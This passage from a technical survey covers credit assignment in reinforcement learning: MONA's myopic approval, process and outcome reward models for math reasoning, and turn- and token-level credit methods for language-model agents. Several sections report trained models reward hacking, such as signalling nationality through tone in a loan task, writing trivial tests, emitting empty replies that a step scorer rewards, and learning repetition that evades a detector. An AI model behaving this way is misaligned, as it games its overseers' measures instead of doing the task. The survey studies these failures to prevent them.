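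One experiment tested a version of the fourth option. A frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because tone influenced the frozen model's decisions. Myopic training didn't prevent this because the immediate reward now included the benefit of the hack.

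Credit assignment involves a difficult trade-off. Rerunning the task from the same situation, as in Zhang's definition of credit, accurately measures how much an action contributed to the final reward. But if that reward can be hacked, this method also gives credit to actions that prepare the hack.

### The cost in performance

MONA generally earns less training reward because it doesn't maximise the total. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. An overseer who agreed with those experts would not have approved the move.

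An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. If the approval for an action is the expected return from following an expert's policy afterwards, the agent chooses the best next action given that continuation, so its return is at least as high as the expert's. If the approval is the value function of an optimal policy, the agent learns an optimal policy.

An intermediate design optimises the task reward over a few steps and uses approval for what comes later. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. Even with considerable noise, the agent performed well at some horizons without reward hacking. This is not guaranteed in general, because an agent can set up a longer hack by accident and then exploit it within its short horizon.

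MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore need to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They considered better monitoring a more suitable first response for those systems.

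Heath also tested approval from an imperfect overseer. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of the hack, then used the difference between their estimates as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO experiments, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

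### Selecting models and overseers by long-run results

MONA's proof covers the updates to a single agent, but not a developer's choice of which trained agent to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 MONA agents on the coding task and keeps the one with the highest total reward. If broad and narrow tests earn the same approval, the myopic updates don't favour either, so the agents may differ by chance in how narrow their tests are. The agent with the narrowest tests may well have the highest total, because its programs pass more easily.

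A single choice of this kind can only pick out a habit that one of the agents already has. Population-based training repeats the choice, copies the chosen agents' policies and trains the copies further, so small differences can build up. Copying policies also gives it more control than an outer loop that only chooses settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that population-based training could restore the incentive MONA removes, but neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested MONA inside such an outer loop.

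Selecting overseers can have the same effect. Suppose one overseer penalises trivial tests and another slightly prefers them because they are easy to check. In the earlier example, agents trained with the first overseer earn a total of about 0.7, while those trained with the second earn about 1.1. A developer who selects the overseer whose agents earn the most will choose the second, which encourages the hack.

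Retraining the overseer on the agent's results goes further and can restore the long-run incentive, even though each update is still myopic in form. If the overseer learns to predict the agent's discounted future return, its approval approaches γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The MONA objective then becomes r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which is what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises.

Selecting agents by long-run results can be safe if the agents can't manipulate the measure. In the coding task, the separate tests would favour agents that solve the whole problem, because the agent doesn't write those tests. The researchers had such tests because they designed the task, but a developer may have only the reward that the agent can influence. Ordinary training scored higher than MONA on that reward in both the coding and loan tasks, so a developer who used it to compare the two methods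 would have chosen the one that produced the reward hacking.

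## Mathematical reasoning: rewards for steps and rewards for answers

MONA rewards an action according to an overseer's judgement instead of the action's later results. Researchers face a similar choice in mathematical reasoning, and they have measured the results of both options. A language model writes a solution as a series of steps, usually one per line. An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether the finished solution has the right answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

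Either kind of reward model can select the best of many finished solutions without changing the model that generated them. It can also supply the reward for training that model. A reward model that selects well may still work poorly in training, because training changes the solutions it has to score.

### School problems: little difference in the answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate written solutions. To provide training labels for the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. The ORM needed no annotators because its labels only recorded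 whether the final answer was right.

The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers added up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reached the same answer, then chose the answer with the highest total. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step.

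| How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a lot, and the PRM was only slightly better, perhaps because the ORM had also learned to judge steps. The ORM's scores agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

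They also trained the model to imitate its own best attempts. One version kept solutions with the right answer, another kept the solution the ORM scored highest, and a third used the PRM to pick the best of 96 candidates at every step. The effect of training is clearest when the model writes only one solution, with no selection among alternatives. In that setting, final-answer error fell from 41.1% to 35.0% with answer checking, 31.2% with the ORM and 34.4% with the PRM. Step labels therefore gave no advantage over the ORM in training.

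Trace error depended more on the type of feedback. A model given only five worked examples and then trained on right answers alone had a trace error of 12.4%, even when the ORM chose its solutions. Training the same model on the ORM's scores reduced this to 5.5%. These estimates are noisy because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

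### Competition problems: a clear gain in choosing

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the large models were versions of GPT-4. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

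The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that reached wrong answers, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The process reward model (PRM) scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72. The solutions it chose had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while the outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

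The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions. The large PRM, instead of human annotators, labelled either each step or the solution as a whole. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Training on a small set of step labels worked about as well as training on a large set of outcome labels, which helps explain the earlier result on school problems.

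Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. The 78.2% result is therefore evidence that a PRM is good at choosing among finished answers, but not evidence of how well one works as a training reward.

### Three ways to score a step

A human annotator can judge each step, but this is slow and expensive for advanced problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the annotator with sampling. After each step, a second model completes the solution several times, and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

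Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score the change that a step makes. They measure it with a separate policy μ, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

This is the ordinary advantage, except that it belongs to the prover and not to the model in training.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 8 attempts. In a new attempt, step 1 sets up the right equation, and 3 of 8 continuations succeed. Step 2 contains a sign error, which 1 of 8 continuations corrects. Step 3 states a wrong final answer, so no continuation can succeed. Let the prover be the same model with four tries and a perfect judge to pick the best. If the model succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

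| Point in the solution | Continuations that succeed | Hard label | Soft label | Prover's success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 of 8 | | | 0.414 | |
| After step 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.847 | +0.43 |
| After step 2 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.414 | −0.43 |
| After step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |

An annotator would mark step 2 as wrong. Its hard label is good because one continuation recovered, its soft label is low but still positive, and only its progress score is negative.

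Soft labels also mix the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem. The useful first step in this example gets 0.375. On an easy problem that the model solves 7 times out of 8, a step that merely restates the question would get 0.875, although its progress is 0. As a result, when Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success rate as the training reward, the model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

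### Training with automatic step scores

Wang, Li and colleagues trained models by PPO with a reward after every step. The rewards came from a process reward model (PRM) trained on hard labels, which were derived from eight continuations per step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model (ORM) supplied the reward. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the ORM. For LLaMA2-7B, the gain over the ORM was similar on GSM8K but under one point on MATH. The ORM was a learned model, so these tests do not show that step rewards beat rewards from a program that checks the answer.

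According to Setlur and colleagues, automatic PRMs had until then improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over ORMs. They trained a network to predict the prover's progress and added its output to the reward for the answer. The effective reward for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where π is the model in training and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to differ from the model. If μ and π were the same, the two terms would differ only by V^π(s), apart from the weight α. That value is the same for every step the model could take from s, so it does not affect the average update, which would equal the update from the answer alone multiplied by 1 + α. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails does not help either, because its success rate hardly changes from one step to the next. In one set of search experiments, a prover with four tries did better than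 one with two or 32.

The method resembles potential-based shaping, except that Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, which makes this part of the reward myopic. In the example, the three progress scores sum to −0.41, the final result minus the prover's success rate at the start. If training also credited each step with all the progress that came after it, the intermediate terms would cancel in the same way, and only the answer would matter. Crediting each step separately gives the model information that the final answer doesn't contain, but it removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The paper's analysis reflects this risk, since the improvement shrinks if the prover and the model rank steps very differently.

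Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than 6 points more accurate when trained with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone. They also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a fifth to a sixth of the iterations. The smallest model was the best prover for both sizes, even though training soon made each model stronger than its prover. The iteration count excludes the compute used beforehand to generate the many continuations needed to train the progress network.

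Much of the benefit seems to come from exploration, as it did for HIRO. A progress reward can make the model more likely to repeat a good opening even if the attempt later fails, so the model keeps trying varied approaches. Setlur and colleagues measured how often at least one of N attempts was right. When N was 64 or more, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the same model before reinforcement learning. The version trained with progress rewards still did better than both.

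### Why adding up step scores rewards the wrong solution

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of rewards, which suits points in a game better than the steps of an argument. If a process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a flawed solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and those of a sound solution 0.9 and 0.8, the flawed solution gets the higher total, 1.9 against 1.7.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
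|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Sound: 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The PRM has detected the mistake, but the flawed solution still has the higher sum because it has one more step. A model can raise its total further by adding safe steps that contribute nothing, much as the agent on the grid got more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. The sound solution scores higher if the step scores are combined by taking their minimum or their product. Lightman and colleagues used the product to choose among answers, and Wang, Li and colleagues used the minimum, so PRMs had avoided this problem when they were used only to choose among answers.

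Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought the minimum into training with a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

For the flawed solution, the returns from the three steps are all 0.1, compared with 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1 when scores are summed. Steps before the mistake share its low score, and steps after it would get no credit, positive or negative.

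In practice, PURE only changes the step scores and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. It multiplies each score by a weight,

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

where T is a small constant. With T = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the weights for the flawed solution are about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.9993. The weighted scores sum to 0.10, close to the minimum. For the sound solution they sum to 0.83.

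### The results with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared three rewards: step scores alone, final-answer checks alone, and step scores combined with known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Base model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Steps and 10% of answers |
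|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination had the highest average for all three models, but the largest gain, from 48.3 to 53.3, comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose only from 45.3 to 46.0. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it is 4 to 5.2 points on four of the five benchmarks.

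How the step scores were combined into a return mattered much more than the mix of rewards. When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even when some rewards for answers were included. By step 80 the average score was around 30, well below the untrained model's. When they used the minimum step score instead, training with the same PRM was stable for more than 200 steps. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the answers-only run to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test set.

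The minimum delayed reward hacking without preventing it. In the run with step scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM's scores kept rising. The researchers saw the same thing in every run of this kind and describe three forms of it:

- The model discusses how to approach the problem but never solves it. The PRM had scored such opening remarks highly, and summing the scores strengthened them further.
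- The model writes its whole solution as one enormous step. This happened when the baseline was an average per step, which penalised solutions with more steps.
- The model writes no solution at all, only something like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step before it can tell that nothing follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score.

The third form caused the failure at step 270. Known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent this failure in the main experiments, because an empty response never matches the right answer.

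Answer checking also has weaknesses. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer-checking program accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried to detect repetition and withhold the reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

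### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out of R1

DeepSeek staff helped develop Math-Shepherd, but the company did not use a PRM for its best-known reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an early version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for correct answers and one for the format of its responses. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

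DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises a longer explanation in which DeepSeek lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful early attempts. According to that explanation, it is hard in general reasoning to define what counts as one step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

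PURE's results support the concern about hacking. With step scores alone, PURE failed after 270 training steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400, with the same number of solutions per step (512). The models and reward models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how far a PRM would have had to improve to last through a run as long as R1-Zero's.

For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek still trained R1 with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

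### Three replies to DeepSeek's objections

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs no step labels. It trains a second language model to judge whether whole responses have the right answer, and writes that judgement as a sum over tokens. The reward for token y_t is

β log [π_φ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)],

where π_φ is the probability under the trained judge, π_ref the probability under a fixed reference model, and β a constant. Both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the judge gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token earns 0.69β.

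Answer labels are enough to train the judge because the sum has to predict the outcome, and the judge can keep learning from new attempts as the main model changes. This addresses the difficulty of defining steps and much of the trouble of retraining. *BioPRM* (2026), a study of step checking for biology protocols, notes that the derivation depends on this form of reward model. Cheng and colleagues add that PRIME still relies heavily on known answers. On their five benchmarks, a PRIME model averaged 48.9, and their own answers-only training from the same base model averaged 48.3. The two used different training recipes, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of implicit rewards.

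VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates the value of points within a solution without a learned reward model. The current model finishes the solution several times from each point, and the share of correct answers is that point's value. A step's advantage is the change in value from before the step to after it. In the three-step example, the advantages would be +0.25, −0.25 and −0.125, while GRPO would give all three steps the same negative advantage.

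These are the model's own advantages, which Setlur and colleagues showed add nothing to the average update, so VinePPO's benefit must come from lower noise. It can credit the good first step immediately, while GRPO's errors average out only over many attempts.

This method requires generating extra text. Sampling eight continuations after each of 20 steps, for 16 attempts at a problem, would add 2,560 continuations. The estimates can also be slightly off. Zhang points out that feeding a partial solution back into a model does not exactly restore the state it was in when it wrote that text, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise.

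HICRA (Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment) keeps the reward for the final answer but changes how it distributes credit among the tokens. It identifies planning tokens, such as those where the model switches to another method, and gives them more credit than tokens that carry out routine calculations. It doesn't need a reward model to check each step. But a bad plan still gains credit if the attempt succeeds, because whether credit is positive or negative depends on the result of the whole attempt.

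### Where step rewards help

The best evidence for step scores comes from using them to choose among solutions or guide a search, where the model cannot adapt to the scorer's mistakes. Setlur and colleagues tested a search that scored partial solutions, dropped the weak ones early and continued from the rest. By the paper's more cautious estimate, it matched the accuracy of using an ORM to choose among 128 finished solutions, with between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation.

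Fair comparisons are harder to find for training. PURE needed fewer training steps, but it also had to run a PRM on every solution. It needed fewer known answers too, but this depended on the 800,000 human step labels in PRM800K. Zhang's survey checks whether studies gave competing methods equal budgets, but it does not combine their results into a ranking because the studies differ too much in their models and tasks.

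Step rewards look most useful for training when few problems have known answers, when the model gets too few answers right to learn from them, or when the reasoning itself has to be sound, as in tutoring. R1 shows that outcome rewards can be enough for large training runs on problems that a program can check.

A PRM may also fail on problems unlike those it was trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing PRMs often generalise poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These PRMs also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

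Some recent proposals limit what a learned scorer can do. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to gate step-level supervision in GRPO, because a model trained directly on PRM scores can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program. The model builds its solution from predefined operations, each with a declaration of what it accepts and returns, so the program can check every step without step labels. This works only where steps have a formal structure. The same paper notes that when a model acts through tools, it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct until the outcome is known.

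## Language-model agents: credit for turns and for tokens

ALFWorld is a text-based simulator of household tasks. An agent reads a description of its surroundings, writes a reply containing some reasoning and one action, and reads the result. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet". The agent has to find a cup, wash it at the sink and carry it to the cabinet, and it earns a reward only at the end. An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens, according to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

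Suppose an agent finds a cup on the countertop, picks it up and puts it in the cabinet without washing it. It spends its remaining turns opening drawers and scores 0. With GRPO, every token in the attempt receives the same negative advantage, including those that led the agent to the cup.

The score doesn't show which turn mattered, or which tokens mattered within that turn. Finding the cup was useful, and the mistake came when the agent headed for the cabinet. In that turn, the reply may have restated the task and described the room before the few tokens that specified the cabinet instead of the sink. Process reward models help less here than in mathematics because, as Zhang notes, an agent's intermediate steps can rarely be checked.

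### ArCHer: a critic for turns that rewards tokens

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic that estimates the value of whole turns, then use its estimates to reward the tokens. Here the action a is a whole reply. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γV(s′),

and V(s) towards the average of Q(s, a) over replies that the current model would write. The advantage of a reply, Q(s, a) − V(s), then becomes the reward for its tokens. From there, training works much as in RLHF, with this advantage in place of the reward model's score.

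In the cup task, suppose the agent is at the countertop with the dirty cup and is equally likely to write "go to sink 1" or "go to cabinet 1". If the critic assigns these replies values of 0.7 and 0.3, V(s) is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. In the basic version, every token of "go to sink 1" receives +0.2.

An optional baseline makes the credit finer by subtracting the advantage expected from the text so far. Before "sink", the expected advantage is 0, so "sink" keeps its +0.2. After "sink", the expected advantage is 0.2, so the final "1" receives 0. The words "go to" still receive +0.2 in this reply, but they receive −0.2 in the other reply, so their credit averages to 0.

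The critic can learn repeatedly from stored attempts, and it only has to pass rewards back from turn to turn. Zhou and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on the error of the estimated advantages. The bound is larger by a factor of γ√L for a critic that works token by token, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

ArCHer was tested on text games and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, mostly with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to guess one of 157 words and loses a point for each turn without the right answer. ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000.

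Zhou and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, but the figure comes from one task and one threshold. PPO also discards its data after each update, so much of the gain may come from ArCHer's reuse of data. CHAI is a closer comparison because it also trains a turn-level critic on stored attempts, though it uses the critic only to choose among five replies from a frozen model. CHAI often improved faster than ArCHer at first but ended with worse results. ArCHer did best on the four harder tasks and matched the best earlier method on a simple detective game.

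### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, assigns credit to turns without a critic. It samples a group of attempts at the same task from the same starting state and compares their total scores, as GRPO does. It then looks for states that occur more than once in the group and compares the actions taken there. The advantage of an action is

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ,

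where Aᴱ is the attempt's total reward minus the group mean. Aˢ is the discounted return from the action onwards, minus the mean for all actions from the same state. The researchers set ω to 1.

The table shows four attempts that all reach the countertop with the dirty cup in hand. A success earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the cabinet is open.

| Next action | What follows | Return from here | Aᴱ | Aˢ | Total |
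|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to sink | Washes the cup and puts it away, finishing on the fourth action | 0.73 | +0.50 | +0.41 | +0.91 |
| Go to cabinet | Puts the dirty cup away, takes it out, washes it and returns it, finishing on the seventh action | 0.53 | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.72 |
| Go to cabinet | Leaves the dirty cup there and fails | 0 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| Go to sink | Washes the cup, leaves it on a shelf and fails | 0 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.82 |

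Comparing whole attempts gives no reason to prefer going to the sink over going to the cabinet, because each action appears in one success and one failure. The second comparison gives going to the sink an average advantage of +0.05 and going to the cabinet −0.05. This difference comes entirely from discounting, which gives a higher return to the attempt that finished sooner. Going to the sink was the right choice in the last attempt, but it still receives −0.82 because of a later mistake. Only a larger number of attempts can average out such errors.

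With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GiGPO succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO. On WebShop, the rates were 75.2% for GiGPO, 66.1% for GRPO and 68.7% for PPO. These are averages over three random seeds. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing either part of the advantage clearly lowered performance. The extra calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of about six minutes.

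A second version divides both advantages by their standard deviations. It did about as well on ALFWorld (90.8%) but worse on WebShop (72.8%). The division produces large updates on very easy and very hard tasks. For example, if one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt's episode advantage rises from 0.88 to 2.65.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because an untrained agent often moves in loops. If no state recurs, Aˢ is always 0 and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

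### HiPER: separate credit for subgoals and actions

In the table above, the agents that went to the cabinet had the wrong plan. HiPER makes the plan explicit by splitting each reply into three parts: a decision to keep or switch the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. For the cup task, the subgoals might be "find a cup", "wash the cup" and "put the cup in the cabinet". A subgoal works like an option. The model describes it in its own words and learns when to end it.

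One language model writes all three parts, and one critic makes two kinds of estimate. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return if it pursues subgoal o. In the simplest case, with γ = 1 and each estimate looking only as far as the next one, the three advantages are:

- For a subgoal, the rewards earned while it is active, plus V_high at its end, minus V_high at its start.
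- For an action, its immediate reward plus V_low afterwards, minus V_low before. For the last action under a subgoal, V_high replaces the V_low that follows.
- For the decision to switch, (q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)), where o is the old subgoal, β is the probability of switching, and q is 1 if the agent switches and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the agent has just picked up the dirty cup while pursuing the subgoal "find a cup". The critic gives a value of 0.4 for continuing with this subgoal and 0.7 for choosing a new one. If β is 0.6, switching receives (1 − 0.6) × (0.7 − 0.4) = +0.12 and keeping the old subgoal receives −0.6 × (0.7 − 0.4) = −0.18.

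If the agent then chooses "wash the cup" and V_high is 0.9 when that subgoal ends, the choice receives +0.2. If it chooses "put the cup in the cabinet" and ends at 0.5, the choice receives −0.2. If the critic already predicts 0.5 once the agent has chosen the cabinet, the actions that carry out the subgoal receive 0, and the choice of subgoal receives the whole penalty. Both levels learn from the task's reward, so neither needs a pseudo-reward like the one HIRO's worker uses.

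Peng and colleagues prove that these estimates give an unbiased update if the critic is exact and the estimates use full returns. Under similar assumptions, the action advantages vary no more than those from a method without subgoals. A learned critic only approximates these conditions.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, while GRPO reached 85.4% and PPO 82.8%. On tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away, like the cup task, the rates were 100%, 86.4% and 82.5%. HiPER passed 80% overall after about 50 training steps, while the other two took roughly 140. On WebShop it succeeded on 83.3% of tasks, against published rates of 66.1% for GRPO and 68.7% for PPO. HiPER's agents received no examples of good subgoals. They switched subgoals often early in training and later kept each one for several turns.

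### TRACE and Self-Credit: finding the useful turns in a search

ArCHer and HiPER have to learn a critic from sparse rewards. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for questions with a known answer by measuring how much each tool call helps a frozen copy of the initial model predict that answer. The cup task has no written answer, but a variant could require the agent to report where the cup is, with "drawer 2" as the correct answer.

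After k tool calls, the frozen model gives the correct answer an average log-probability of ℓₖ per token. The remaining gap is dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, where ε is a small constant, and the credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look on the countertop, which is empty | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Open drawer 1, which is empty | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
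| Open drawer 2 and see the cup | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.30 |
| Open the fridge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The credits sum to log(4.0/0.2), or about 3.0. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so, as with potential-based shaping, the agent can't increase it by adding pointless calls.

One-step credit can miss a delayed benefit. For example, a search may return only a list of pages, and the answer appears when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The look at the countertop then receives 0.83, although it revealed nothing useful, and the total credit no longer depends only on the endpoints. TRACE also adds a share of the final result to the last few calls.

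Training adds 0.2 times this turn-level reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In a failed attempt with a GRPO advantage of −1, the look at the countertop would receive −0.83, which is still a penalty but a smaller one.

Tao and colleagues tested TRACE on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3-4B scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 42.6% and 36.4%. GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, at 27.7% and 33.0%, perhaps because exact states recur less often in open-ended searches. Looking further ahead helped TRACE up to a point, but the longest setting lowered its score with the smaller model to 28.9%. These ablations came from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

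Tao and colleagues note that the method suits tasks with short, known answers. A rise in the right answer's probability is also an imperfect sign of progress, since a page could cause it just by mentioning the answer.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent identify the important turns itself. When its context becomes too long, the agent replaces the history with a summary that cites the turns with the most useful evidence. Self-Credit then compares the citations across attempts at the same task. In the cup task, washing the cup gets the most extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do. If both successful and failed attempts cite picking up the cup, that turn gets no extra credit. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite leaving the dirty cup in the cabinet, the penalty for that turn can increase. Without these comparisons,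 the agent could gain extra credit by citing every turn.

These weights multiply the GRPO advantage, so they can't change its sign, and a useful turn in a failed attempt still receives a penalty. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result. In the cup task they don't, because washing the cup helps only if the agent later puts it away.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 points with Qwen3-32B. The test set had only 83 questions, so the larger gain amounts to about seven more correct answers.

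### VETTA: adjusting credit within a turn

GiGPO, TRACE and Self-Credit give all the tokens in a tool-using turn the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic to estimate values before each turn and before each token. They calculate an advantage for the turn and one for each of its tokens, then combine them as

A = A_turn + α(A_token − mean of A_token over the turn).

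Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences between tokens, so the average credit for the turn stays at A_turn.

Suppose going to the sink has a turn advantage of 0.5, and the reply has three tokens with advantages of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.3, so the corrections are −0.2, −0.2 and +0.4. With α = 1, the tokens receive 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which still average 0.5. Adding the two advantages without centring would raise the average to 0.8. With α = 3, the first two tokens would receive −0.1 even though the turn was useful.

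Chen and colleagues used α = 1 on ALFWorld, 3 on WebShop and 0.25 on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VETTA's success rates on these benchmarks were 95.5%, 76.0% and 52.2%. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, VETTA solved 84.9% of Sokoban puzzles when trained with sparse rewards. VETTA had a higher overall success rate on all four benchmarks than every baseline, including GRPO, GiGPO and versions of PPO that assign credit only to turns or only to tokens.

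The critic can also be much smaller than the agent. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two layers of the pretrained model, which cut its computing time on ALFWorld by about 87% compared with using all 28. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, the smaller critic also led to higher success rates. The error ranges in these comparisons come from running each trained agent with three random seeds, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

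### Why the scores don't form a ranking

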